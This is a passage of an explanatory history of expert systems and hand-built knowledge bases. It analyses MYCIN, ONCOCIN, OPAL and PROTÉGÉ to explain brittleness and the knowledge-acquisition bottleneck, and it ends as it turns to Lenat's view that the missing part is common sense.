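# Why expert systems and hand-built knowledge bases were brittle, and the turn to knowledge written in natural language

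## How expert systems worked and what "brittle" meant

An expert system is a computer program that does a specialist's task, such as choosing a drug or finding the fault in a machine, by reasoning over facts and rules that people have written out for it. These make up its knowledge base, and a separate part, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case. AI researchers built the first expert systems in the 1960s, companies adopted them in the early 1980s, and the name largely dropped out of use during the 1990s. Many of these programs did well, and a few did as well as specialists, on cases within the narrow task they were built for. Outside that task they could fail badly, and building and correcting the knowledge base took more labour than most people had hoped. Researchers have never agreed on why, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

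The idea of improving a program by telling it things is older than expert systems. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, probably a part of predicate logic, and draw immediate consequences from them. Conventional programs consist of commands, and anyone who wants to change one has to know how the existing commands fit together. McCarthy wanted users to be able to add statements of fact with little or no knowledge of how the program worked. The program could combine a new statement with what it already held, and the meaning of statements depends much less on their order than the meaning of commands does. Commands were still faster to carry out. McCarthy also argued that a program could not be expected to learn something it could not be told.

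The Advice Taker was only a proposal, but McCarthy and Minsky described a programming language for symbolic expressions that they meant to use for it in a progress report from MIT. The language became LISP, and a group at Stanford University later used it to write MYCIN, the best-known expert system.

McCarthy's paper left open how much a program would need to be told about any one field. The Stanford group concluded that it would need a great deal, based on its experience with DENDRAL, a program begun in the mid-1960s that worked out the structure of organic molecules from the fragments a mass spectrometer records. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, credits DENDRAL as the first AI program to stress specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) drew the general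 principle that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and "only very secondarily" from its method of inference. He argued that people are much the same, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. This was a hypothesis drawn from one laboratory's projects, and nobody had tested it by varying the knowledge and the inference method separately, but it set the agenda, which was to keep the inference engine simple and put the effort into the knowledge.

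That effort needed a new kind of worker, the knowledge engineer, who interviews experts and turns what they say into a knowledge base. Feigenbaum saw from the start that this would be difficult, writing that much of what experts know is private because they cannot state it. This is now usually called tacit knowledge. He thought that patiently working through many specific cases would bring it out.

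### Five rules about houseplants

A rule is an if-then statement. When its conditions hold, the engine may draw its conclusion or take its action. Here is a very small but complete rule base for advising owners of sick houseplants.

1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the roots are short of air.
2. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is dry, then the plant is short of water.
3. If the roots are short of air, then the plant needs a dry spell.
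4. If the plant is short of water, then advise watering it today.
5. If the plant needs a dry spell and is not a seedling, then advise no water for two weeks.

Suppose the owner of a rubber plant types in that the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. In forward chaining, the engine starts from these facts and looks for rules whose conditions they satisfy. Rule 1 applies and adds the conclusion that the roots are short of air. That satisfies the condition of rule 3, which adds that the plant needs a dry spell. Rule 5, the last in this chain of three, applies if the plant needs a dry spell and is not a seedling. The owner has typed nothing about the plant's age, so the engine uses the closed-world assumption, treating whatever it cannot prove from the knowledge base and the facts as false. It therefore concludes that the plant is not a seedling and advises no water for two weeks, which is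 sensible for an overwatered rubber plant.

Backward chaining works in the opposite direction, from the question to the facts. The engine starts with the rules that end in advice, which are rules 4 and 5. Rule 4 requires a plant short of water, which only rule 2 can establish, so the program displays a question about the leaves and then one about the soil. The answer "wet" means that rule 2 fails, and therefore rule 4 does too. The engine then tries rule 5, which depends on rule 3, which in turn depends on rule 1. Rule 1's conditions now hold, and the program displays a final question about whether the plant is a seedling. The advice is the same, but the user answers questions only when a rule requires them, and the program can display the current rule if the user wonders why a question has come up.

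The same owner then buys a papyrus, a marsh plant that grows with its roots under water. The pot stands in a dark hallway, and the leaves turn yellow from lack of light. The soil is wet, as it should be. The engine applies rules 1, 3 and 5 as before and advises no water for two weeks, which may well kill the plant.

Every step in this chain follows the rules. Rule 1 is true of the plants its author had in mind, but nothing in it shows where it stops being true. The system gives this advice in the same words and just as firmly as the good advice about the rubber plant, so the owner has no sign that it is wrong.

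The obvious repair is to add "and the plant is not a marsh plant" to rule 1. This helps only if somebody tells the engine that a papyrus is a marsh plant. If the owner doesn't know, the engine applies the closed-world assumption, treats the papyrus as an ordinary houseplant, and gives the same bad advice. Some healthy crotons also have yellow leaves, so the rule needs another exception. Each exception is easy to write down once somebody has thought of it.

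### MYCIN

MYCIN, begun at Stanford in 1972, worked in the same way. It was meant to advise physicians on drugs for severe infections, at first of the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism, so a physician must choose drugs that cover the likely and the most dangerous candidates without prescribing everything at once. MYCIN's knowledge base listed 120 organisms and held about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book. The engine mainly used backward chaining.

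Medical rules are seldom certain, so each carried a number, its certainty factor. A typical rule runs: if the culture comes from the blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence, 0.4, that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. The number records how much more strongly the expert believes the conclusion after learning the conditions than before. Read as a pure probability, which the builders warned against, it would approximate

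(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where h is the conclusion and e the evidence: the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Two rules that support the same conclusion with factors x and y combine to x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules of 0.1 each thus give 0.19, just short of the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it pursued a conclusion further.

The team later conceded that its theoretical justification for these numbers was flawed, and that the numbers mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. Precision hardly mattered in practice, since experts needed no more than four or five grades of strength and changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 did little. More important for brittleness, a factor of 0.4 expresses the expert's doubt about the conclusion in the sort of case the expert had in mind, but gives no information about whether the patient at hand is that sort of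 case.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a test of the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked the cases, with at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous kinds. For each case the team collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. MYCIN and the eight Stanford participants worked from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing who had written which or that one author was a program. They marked each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and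 the first two grades counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
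| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty average was 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty, and the published significance test shows that the ten prescribers differed among themselves, which does not establish that MYCIN beat the faculty. The "not acceptable" ratings also partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN lost its majority by prescribing penicillin alone, which four of the eight judges had also chosen. MYCIN seems to have performed at the level of good specialists on hard cases of one disease. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases are few. All ten lay within the field that MYCIN's rules covered, and the test was not designed to find the limits of that field.

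MYCIN never entered routine care, and the team never ran the ward trial it had planned. It stopped work on the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, a year before the evaluation appeared in print. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. Physicians could not volunteer the fact they thought decisive and had to wait for the right question. They preferred to telephone a colleague. The program needed large, expensive machines, and it covered too narrow a range of illness to be worth the trouble. The builders had assumed that a proven need and a high-performing program would be enough, and they later called this naive. Hardly any of these reasons concern wrong advice, so MYCIN's absence from hospitals is poor evidence that brittleness caused its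 failure.

MYCIN was still brittle. McCarthy tried to trick it by entering a culture of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a foetus, for a male patient, and MYCIN accepted the entry. Its knowledge base included a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but nothing connected that rule to where a sample came from.

### Three separate faults

Brittleness is sudden failure, often without warning, on cases the builders did not foresee. The people who built these systems knew about it. Buchanan (1981), one of MYCIN's leading designers, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the characteristics of the state of the art in his survey *Research on Expert Systems*. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) similarly complained that the rules often leave their limits unstated. They called MYCIN a shallow system because it linked symptoms to diseases with no model of how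 a disease produces its symptoms.

MYCIN's builders used redundancy as a defence. If several rules lead from different findings to the same conclusion, one missing test or one bad rule will seldom change the result. This helps with errors in the data and gaps in the rules, but much less when the program lacks a concept altogether. Ten more rules about leaves and soil would not have saved the papyrus, because the program had no concept of marsh plants. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that an unsuitable set of concepts was harder to fix than faulty data or rules, and that the team tended to add more rules before rethinking the framework.

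The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is a different kind of fault because it arises before a program is useful. Getting knowledge out of experts and into the program is slow and expensive. Buchanan cited an estimate by the British AI researcher Donald Michie that a knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, including the time to find and correct errors, and judged MYCIN's rate comparable. INTERNIST, which diagnosed about 500 diseases in internal medicine, took more than ten years to build, with an expert physician working full time alongside colleagues and students. The MYCIN team tried to do without the knowledge engineer. Attempts to have experts enter their knowledge directly largely failed, and the team judged that preparing simplified journal articles for a program to read would take as much thought as writing the rules.

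A knowledge base also needs upkeep, which means correcting and extending it as its field and its uses change. A rule that was right when the expert stated it can be wrong three years later. One of the ten meningitis cases called for a drug combination that, at the time, only recent issues of specialist journals recommended. MYCIN's rules included the combination because someone had kept them up to date.

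These faults often occur together, but a system can have one without the others. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests, met hardly any bottleneck. Feigenbaum reported that its 55 rules took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be to count. The task was small, and the engineers could reuse MYCIN's inference engine. DENDRAL's knowledge took years to build up but needed little upkeep because, as Bobrow and colleagues observed, the knowledge needed to interpret spectra is fairly static. R1, later XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, did its daily work well but remained costly to maintain. The houseplant rules are brittle even though they take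 only ten minutes to write and are unlikely to go out of date.

Fixing one fault may therefore leave the others in place. A faster way of entering rules, for instance, would ease the bottleneck, but the resulting program could still fail on the first papyrus.

### The boom and what became of it

Commercial interest grew because the engine was separate from the knowledge, so a builder could remove MYCIN's medical rules and replace them with others. The Stanford group did this and named the result EMYCIN, the first widely known expert system "shell". *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) describes how such shells multiplied and moved from costly research machines to personal computers. Governments also provided money. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project at the start of the decade, and Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme.

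In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) looks back on those years as a researcher who took part. He recalls that the main international AI conference of 1985 drew more than 7,500 people and felt like a rock concert. He reprints a market table from that year, which lists expert-system revenue as 4 in 1981 and 810 in 1990, and revenue for the whole AI market as 55 and 4,245 in the same years. The table gives no unit, but it is probably millions of dollars. The figures for the later years are projections, and by Gaines's account the projected market does not seem to have materialised. In 2000, Teknowledge, one of the first companies to come out of the Stanford project, had about 50 employees and annual revenue of 12 million dollars. Most of the firms in a well-known list of shell vendors had disappeared, and many of the survivors had moved into electronic commerce.

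The record of expert systems was mixed, and many modest ones worked despite their brittleness. Shadbolt quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who in 1987 was surprised by how many commercially useful problems, often fault diagnosis in one piece of equipment, could be solved with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer. Gaines describes an expert system at the drug company Eli Lilly that staff called "Phil in a box". It took over checking fermentation data from a specialist named Phil, which freed 40 hours of his month, and it paged a person when it encountered a problem or its result was uncertain. But four of the six landmark systems Shadbolt names never got past the prototype stage.

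Gaines attributes the decline of expert systems to the absorption of much of their technology into ordinary software. Companies now keep "business rules" for prices, taxes or procedures in a separate layer of their systems, and few people think of this as artificial intelligence. Absorption probably explains a good part of the decline, but it does not explain the systems' faults. The small systems that succeeded had narrow tasks, with few unforeseen cases and rules that fit on a few pages. People still disagreed about why it was so hard to go beyond such systems.

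Mark Musen and Johan van der Lei argued in 1988 that the hard part of building an expert system is the domain model, the set of concepts, relations and steps used to represent a field, and that writing the rules comes afterward. Douglas Lenat, who founded the Cyc project to write down everyday knowledge, held that expert systems failed when their specialized rules didn't cover a case because they had no common sense to fall back on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist John Holland started from very different positions, but both concluded that skill has to be learned from experience and cannot be written down in advance. Peter Clark and others have blamed formal representation, which required translating all knowledge into fixed symbols and exact inference rules, and have proposed leaving the knowledge in ordinary language.

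## Musen and van der Lei: the hard part is building a model of the field

Mark Musen of Stanford University and Johan van der Lei of Erasmus University in Rotterdam argued that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and brittleness both come from the difficulty of building a model of the domain. Somebody has to decide which features of a case the program will record and which categories it will sort cases into. These decisions take a long time, which causes the bottleneck. The program later proves brittle because it cannot take into account anything the model leaves out.

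Musen and van der Lei made the argument in a 1988 book chapter, *Of Brittleness and Bottlenecks*, and again in 1989 in *Knowledge Engineering for Clinical Consultation Programs*, an article for people who build medical software. In the article, they added that statistical pattern-recognition programs have the same difficulty, although their builders seldom discuss it. Van der Lei reprinted the article alongside studies of his own in his 1991 doctoral thesis, *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*.

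### Why experts cannot hand over what they know

In the 1980s people usually blamed the bottleneck on poor communication. Knowledge engineers were new to the expert's field and did not know which questions to ask, and experts did not know which parts of their expertise a program needed. People commonly described the work as transferring expertise from the expert's head to the machine through a narrow channel. The work was slow, and Musen and van der Lei cite an estimate of 20 to 50 person-years for a typical commercial expert system of the time.

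Randall Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS in 1976 on the assumption that the channel between expert and knowledge engineer was the whole problem, and that experts could get round it by typing in their own knowledge. Musen (1989), in *Automated Support for Building and Extending Expert Models*, reports that the physicians TEIRESIAS was meant for never used it. About twenty more tools followed, most of them meant to make the knowledge engineer unnecessary, and none had done so for production-quality systems.

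Musen's explanation comes from the psychology of skill, which describes learning in three stages. In the cognitive stage, a learner finds out from instruction or by watching others which action suits which circumstances, and often rehearses this in words. In the associative stage, the learner practises these connections and begins to do without the words. By the autonomous stage, practice has made the knowledge tacit, and the person acts quickly and correctly without being aware of the connections. Experts may still remember what they learned as novices, but they no longer work that way. As a result, experts are often least able to describe the knowledge that builders most want to put into a program, which the psychologist Paul Johnson called the paradox of expertise.

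Johnson saw a clear case of this when he enrolled in classes at the University of Minnesota's medical school for his research on diagnosis. He also watched one of his teachers work on the wards, and the teacher's practice seemed to contradict the lessons. When Johnson raised this, the teacher agreed, saying "I don't know how I actually do diagnosis". The teacher had to teach something, and so made up plausible procedures and hoped the students would turn them into effective ones.

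Johnson called such accounts reconstructed methods, as opposed to the authentic methods that experts use in practice. Whole professions endorse reconstructed methods and base their textbooks on them, but these methods do not always work. Unlike this teacher, most experts do not realize that they are describing a reconstructed method. Musen cites a study in which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various factors when choosing investments, then used regression to compute the weights that best fitted the brokers' actual decisions. The two sets of weights agreed poorly, and the more years of experience the brokers had, the less accurate their own accounts were.

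The three-stage theory would predict this effect of experience. But a regression shows which factors best predict a decision, not necessarily how the broker reached it, especially if several factors are correlated. An experiment on soybean diseases is probably better evidence. In it, rules that plant pathologists stated did worse than rules a computer derived from their diagnoses.

Some researchers concluded that engineers should try harder to uncover the methods experts actually use, by asking fewer leading questions or by observing experts as anthropologists would. Musen thought this cumbersome and often impractical. In his view, engineers and experts together build a theory of how a class of professionals does a task, then test it on cases and revise it, much as scientists do with theories of nature. Each side starts with its own mental picture of the work. The pictures converge because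 both sides must commit to a knowledge base that anyone can examine, and because test cases keep exposing mistakes in it. The finished knowledge base may perform worse than the expert, and it does not reproduce the expert's thinking, but other people can inspect it, extend it and pass it on.

Feigenbaum had also recommended working patiently through cases, but he expected this to bring out knowledge that the expert already had. Musen saw the cases as a test of something that the engineer and the expert had invented. Musen (1993) later wrote in *There's no theory better than that of a practical tool* that perhaps nothing divided the field more than whether a knowledge base can model human thinking or only the ability to solve a problem. The builders of the first rule-based systems had seen little to argue about, because their experts seemed to talk in rules and the builders assumed that the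 experts used those rules.

### What the model leaves out

Musen and van der Lei attribute brittleness to the selectivity of every model. A system is likely to mishandle a case whose important features its model leaves out. MYCIN, for example, had no specific knowledge of pneumonia or sinusitis. It printed a warning to enter only cases of meningitis or of bacteria in the blood, but users could still enter a pneumonia patient as a case of blood infection. MYCIN would then give advice that nobody could interpret. By 1989 its knowledge base also lacked Legionnaires' disease, some AIDS-associated infections, and a decade of improvements in antibiotics.

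Builders can mark some of these limits in advance. ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised physicians on chemotherapy, had several rules that made it withhold advice and refer the physician to a senior cancer specialist. One applied when the patient had a positive bone-marrow biopsy, was not on a first visit, and had too few white blood cells or platelets for treatment.

Edward Shortliffe, one of ONCOCIN's designers, later described a case that no rule of this kind covered, because the system's model of cancer treatment left out events in a patient's life such as weddings. ONCOCIN recommended full doses of chemotherapy for a young woman with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Her physician disregarded the recommendation because she was going to be a bridesmaid the next day and did not want to feel sick during the ceremony.

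The bridesmaid case illustrates brittleness well, but not the paradox of expertise, because nothing about it is tacit. Any oncologist would have agreed at once that a patient may want to put off treatment for a wedding, but nobody had thought to mention it. Musen and van der Lei discuss both features that experts cannot put into words and unusual cases that builders fail to consider, but the psychology they rely on explains only the first kind of omission. AIDS is a third kind, since nobody could have described it to MYCIN's builders in the 1970s. Better interviewing would help with only some of these gaps in a model.

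Some systems, such as the houseplant rules, had one fault without the other. Musen and van der Lei's claim of a common cause can still hold, because a common cause need not produce both faults at once. A builder who spends little effort on the model avoids the bottleneck but gets a brittle program, while one who works on it for years may get a program that fails less often. Musen and van der Lei do not state this trade-off, but it follows from their account. The account also fits PUFF, whose field was so small that a good model took little work.

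One of van der Lei's studies suggests that some of the trouble comes from how people describe a case, whether a person or a program does the reasoning. Van der Lei gave an internist with a known interest in high blood pressure the computer records of five patients from a general practice. The internist reviewed their treatment without being allowed to question the treating doctor, and made 48 comments. The treating doctor considered more than half of them relevant, and dismissed the others mostly because the internist had misunderstood the doctor's intentions or reasoning. A panel of three other general practitioners rarely agreed on which comments were worth making. Of the 48, 18 met the study's standard for acceptance and 4 met its standard for rejection, while opinion on the other 26 was scattered.

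The internist had plenty of medical knowledge and common sense but, like a program, worked only from the record. The study was small, with five patients and one reviewer, but it suggests that a better reasoner would still make mistakes if the description of the case left out what the doctor was trying to achieve.

### The same difficulty in pattern recognition

A pattern-recognition program classifies cases statistically. Its designer chooses the categories and the features to measure, and an algorithm learns from example cases how to assign a category based on those features. Comparing these programs with expert systems is useful because a fault found in both is unlikely to come from if-then rules.

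Musen and van der Lei found old complaints about the choice of features. Laveen Kanal and B. Chandrasekaran wrote in 1969 that the theory of pattern recognition had become identical to the statistical theory of classification, because it was so hard to develop a theory of how people form features. Makoto Nagao wrote in 1986 that designers still chose features by instinct. In many early projects, the statisticians never saw how features were chosen. Specialists in the field collected the cases and measurements and handed over the finished data, so any bottleneck was the specialists' problem.

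Brittleness was already familiar in 1969, though not under that name, when J. H. Munson warned that a program that reads all the handwriting in its designer's laboratory may do embarrassingly badly on bank cheques. He also warned that a program developed on the electrocardiograms of adult men may fail on those of women, children or people used to high altitude. Musen and van der Lei give the example of a statistical program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. If its developer does not think of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, the program will appear brittle wherever that disease is common. Some classifiers can put a puzzling case in a "reject" category, much as ONCOCIN could refer a patient to a specialist. This works only if the oddity shows in the features that the program measures. Otherwise the program classifies the case as usual and gives no sign that anything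 is wrong.

Statistical models have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit, and a designer can calculate which features are redundant and roughly how many examples the program needs. Musen and van der Lei thought that this clarity removed one major source of brittleness. But while the calculations help a designer discard useless features, they don't help with thinking of missing ones.

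The comparison supports the claim that modelling is the common difficulty. It also shows that the paradox of expertise, experts' poor insight into their own skill, does not fully explain brittleness. A statistical program takes its weights from cases, so experts do not need to state them, but it still fails when people choose the wrong features or an unrepresentative set of examples.

### Separating the method from the content

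The remedy was for the engineer to make modelling a deliberate step before choosing rules or any other notation. Musen and van der Lei drew on Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who had distinguished the knowledge level from the symbol level. A knowledge-level description covers a system's goals, the actions open to it, and the knowledge it needs to choose among them. The rules and data structures that produce this behaviour belong to the symbol level. Musen and van der Lei thought that describing a system as "forward-chaining production rules" was about as informative as saying that a statistical formula uses arithmetic. In *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems*, Chandrasekaran similarly complained that most work at the level of rules and logic was too low-level to describe knowledge and its use well. He proposed assembling systems from building blocks, each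 suited to one basic type of problem.

A problem-solving method is an abstract description of how to solve a type of problem, without the facts of any particular field. Musen's main example is heuristic classification, which William Clancey identified by reviewing several existing expert systems, including MYCIN. A program using this method first turns the raw data into a more general description of the case. It then uses a rule of thumb, the heuristic match, to go from that description to a broad class of solutions, and finally narrows the class to a specific answer.

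In MYCIN, a white-cell count below 2,500 per cubic millimetre of blood means the patient has leukopenia, a shortage of white cells. A patient with leukopenia is immunosuppressed and therefore counts as a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences. The heuristic match links compromised hosts to infection with gram-negative bacteria, and refinement narrows this to one species, *E. coli*.

An engineer who knows this pattern can ask which entities the system will classify, which of their features matter, how to abstract from those features, what the system may recommend, and which heuristics connect the abstractions to the recommendations. For the houseplant adviser, the engineer would know to ask about relevant features, but would not learn from the pattern to consider the light in the hallway or the habitat of the species. Musen and van der Lei acknowledged that enormous problems remain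 even with such a framework, because engineers and experts still have to invent the features and abstractions and try them out.

Musen also noted a trade-off between how widely a method applies and how much it guides the engineer. Heuristic classification fits many diagnostic tasks, but it gives limited guidance because it builds in few assumptions about them. A more specialised method gives more help, but the engineer has to foresee whether it will suit the task.

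Musen combined the use of methods with a division of labour between engineers and experts. A physician may be unable to explain how they diagnose an infection, but can easily list the differences between bacterial and fungal meningitis. Musen called such facts content knowledge and saw little reason to doubt experts when they supplied it. He therefore proposed that engineers and experts build the domain model together, after which the experts could extend it on their own. He found support in a report on KNACK, a tool for building programs that write technical reports. Experts who used KNACK without engineers had trouble creating a model of the task, but found it much easier to fill in a model that engineers had helped develop.

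### OPAL and PROTÉGÉ

ONCOCIN was a good system to try this on. Its knowledge base had to contain the detailed written plans that physicians follow when giving experimental chemotherapy, and engineers and cancer specialists typically spent several weeks encoding each plan by hand. Musen and his colleagues built OPAL, a program that already contained a model of chemotherapy. Users entered a new plan by filling in forms on the screen and arranging icons into a flowchart. For example, a physician could use one form to specify how treatment should change if the level of bilirubin in the blood, a sign of liver trouble, rose above a given value. OPAL then converted the entries into a knowledge base that ONCOCIN could use.

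Musen reports that physicians used OPAL to enter 36 treatment plans in 1986, and that each plan took a few hours or days. Before that, building OPAL had taken 3.5 person-years.

In *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, Birmingham and Klinker (1993) give a less impressive account of the same 36 plans. They report that a plan took about one week with OPAL and about six weeks by hand, and that knowledge engineers, not physicians, did the work. The disagreement about who used OPAL matters because Musen's division of labour depends on experts being able to extend a model alone. Both accounts agree that OPAL saved a lot of time. If it saved one person five weeks on each of 36 plans, it saved 180 weeks in total, or about 3.5 years, so in a single year OPAL would have saved more work than it took to build. This depends on having dozens of similar knowledge bases to build,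 and such a tool would have been a waste of effort for a single small system like PUFF.

OPAL was fast because its set of concepts was fixed. A physician could enter a completely new drug, since the model had a place for drugs, but could not add a new kind of concept. Musen thought the model was usually sufficient because chemotherapy under a written plan is highly stylised and the forms used words as cancer specialists ordinarily did. When the model did need changing, programmers had to alter code throughout OPAL.

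Musen built PROTÉGÉ, a tool for making tools like OPAL, to address that problem. It assumed a single problem-solving method, skeletal-plan refinement, in which a program starts with an outline plan and works out its parts in increasing detail. A knowledge engineer described a field to PROTÉGÉ by filling in forms about the components of a plan, the actions that can change it, and the data that may call for those actions. For research on high blood pressure, the components were tablets, tests and waiting periods, the actions included raising a dose or stopping a tablet, and the data included blood pressure and pulse.

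PROTÉGÉ used this description to generate a program called HTN, in which a physician could draw up a particular treatment plan. The physician might specify that the dose should rise if a seated patient's diastolic pressure exceeded 90. Musen also used PROTÉGÉ to produce a new version of OPAL that did everything the original did. Each program took only a few days' work.

The contrast between a few days and 3.5 person-years somewhat overstates PROTÉGÉ's benefit. The team already had a working model of chemotherapy when it generated the new OPAL, and much of the original effort had presumably gone into finding that model. Musen did not claim that PROTÉGÉ could find one. Engineers and specialists still had to work out the model by traditional means, and PROTÉGÉ gave them a structure and notation for recording it.

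### Faster building or less brittleness?

The evidence that these tools sped up the building of knowledge bases is reasonable, though informal. Musen wrote that nobody had formally evaluated many aspects of OPAL. Once the engineers saw how quickly it worked, they were reluctant to encode plans by hand just for an academic comparison. He also cited a validation study in which knowledge bases from OPAL performed at the level of experts. But MYCIN matched specialists on meningitis and was still brittle, so this result cannot show that OPAL's knowledge bases handled unforeseen cases better.

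There is some reason to think they did not, because a tool that makes it easier to extend a model also makes it easier to reproduce the model's gaps. OPAL let people fill in ONCOCIN's model of chemotherapy more quickly, but that model had no place for weddings, so each of the 36 plans would have had the same gap.

Good modelling tools can find more limited kinds of gaps. Birmingham and Klinker describe SALT, which engineers used to build a system for configuring elevators. SALT checked that the user had supplied a way to calculate every quantity in the design and a remedy for every constraint that a design might violate. CGEN, a tool for computer design, went further because it worked with an expert system that could detect some gaps in its own knowledge. If the system had chosen a part but had no knowledge of how to connect it, it paused and asked an expert for the missing knowledge. CGEN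 acquired over 5,000 rules and was used at a dozen sites.

This is a partial step towards a program that can detect its own limits. It worked because the model already specified that every part must have connections, so missing ones were easy to detect. Birmingham and Klinker also imagine a tool whose model treats memory and processors as physically separate, and an expert who tries to describe a new chip that combines them. The tool may register a contradiction, but someone has to change its basic assumptions before it can accept the chip. Musen and van der Lei conceded in their 1989 article that no tool could detect brittleness that arises because experts cannot articulate a relevant feature or because builders have failed to consider unusual cases. They left it to users, who presumably understand the field more broadly than the program does, to notice when its advice did not fit.

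Birmingham and Klinker found that the tools were brittle too, because each assumed a problem-solving method and broke down on tasks that the method did not suit. Before SALT could handle a scheduling problem, its developers had to redefine its method and some of the kinds of knowledge it collected. Knowledge engineers used KNACK to create most of the knowledge for nine prototype systems in very different fields, but in every case they had to change or extend the result. It was also hard to tell beforehand whether a tool would fit a task, because people recognise a task by its details, and an abstract description of a method leaves those out. The tools were at least as complex as the expert systems they produced, so a poor fit created a lot of work.

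Explicit modelling probably helps with brittleness mainly after someone has noticed a failure. If the oncologists had decided that ONCOCIN should take account of events in a patient's life, the original OPAL would have required programmers to find and rewrite the affected code. With PROTÉGÉ, an engineer could have added a new kind of data to the model and generated a revised tool, perhaps within days. An expert may also notice an omission earlier in forms that list everything a system can consider than in several hundred separate rules. However, the expert who fills in the forms is usually not the physician who later reads the advice, and that physician still sees no warning. In his 1993 editorial, Musen suggested that the practical success of such tools in some sense validates the theory behind them. Their success supports his theory of how to build knowledge bases, but it is weak evidence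 that better modelling cures brittleness.

### KADS and the later versions of Protégé

Researchers in Europe developed the modelling approach into a general methodology called KADS. In *The Evolution of Protégé*, Gennari, Musen and colleagues describe four layers in its model of expertise. The domain layer holds the static facts of the field, the inference layer holds the individual reasoning steps, the task layer sets the order of those steps, and the strategy layer covers the choice among alternative tasks. A KADS model was usually a written specification that guided programmers when they built the system separately. Gennari and colleagues thought this suited projects in which organisational problems outweighed technical ones. However, Musen had valued being able to run a model on test cases to see where it goes wrong, which is impossible with a written specification. A later version, CommonKADS,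 introduced more precise languages for the models and a library of reusable methods.

Protégé went through three complete rewrites over more than a decade. Knowledge bases from the first version worked with only one method, skeletal-plan refinement, so the second version separated the method from the description of the field. That description became an ontology, a formal statement of the classes in a field, their properties and their relations. The developers hoped to combine different methods with different ontologies, and they had some success. They applied SALT's method for configuring elevators to the structure of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. They could leave the ribosome knowledge base unchanged, but they had to write mappings to translate its terms into those the method required. Gennari and colleagues acknowledge that such mappings do not guarantee successful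 reuse. Choosing a suitable method automatically remained a research goal.

The second version also tested Musen's division of labour, because engineers were supposed to finish the ontology before experts entered the content, and work often did not happen in that order. If an engineer changed a class after experts had filled in examples of it, the entry forms changed and some of the experts' entries could disappear or become invalid. Developers also wanted to see the forms while they were still designing the ontology, and they revised it in response to what they saw. The third version therefore let them update the forms directly from the latest ontology, and the fourth combined the separate tools into one.

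Musen anticipated some of this in 1989, when he wrote that entering content often reveals deficiencies in the model. Experience with Protégé supports his view that modelling is a creative process of trial and revision, but the engineer's work and the expert's are less clearly separated than he proposed.

Sharing models was harder than sharing software. Protégé's third version let users include an existing ontology, of drugs and laboratory tests for example, in a new knowledge base. They could add more specialised concepts to it but could not alter the original. An earlier attempt to exchange knowledge bases with Ontolingua, another Stanford system, had produced no significant sharing, although it did encourage work on common standards. By the time of the fourth version, Protégé-2000, hundreds of people and research groups had used Protégé, many of them in fields far from medical planning.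 Gennari and colleagues attribute this success to a flexible, well-supported environment for developers. Such wide use suggests that many people wanted help building models, as Musen and van der Lei's diagnosis would predict. The history of Protégé offers little evidence about how the finished systems behaved on cases outside those models.

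## Lenat and Cyc: the missing part is common sense

Any adult knows that a man cannot supply amniotic fluid and that a bridesmaid would not want to feel sick at the wedding. MYCIN and ONCOCIN could not use such facts. Musen and van der Lei treated these omissions as gaps in a particular model, but John McCarthy and Douglas Lenat saw a pattern in them. When people's specialized knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge, which is weaker but usually prevents the silliest mistakes. An expert system has only its specialized rules, so it cannot do this when it meets a case they don't cover.

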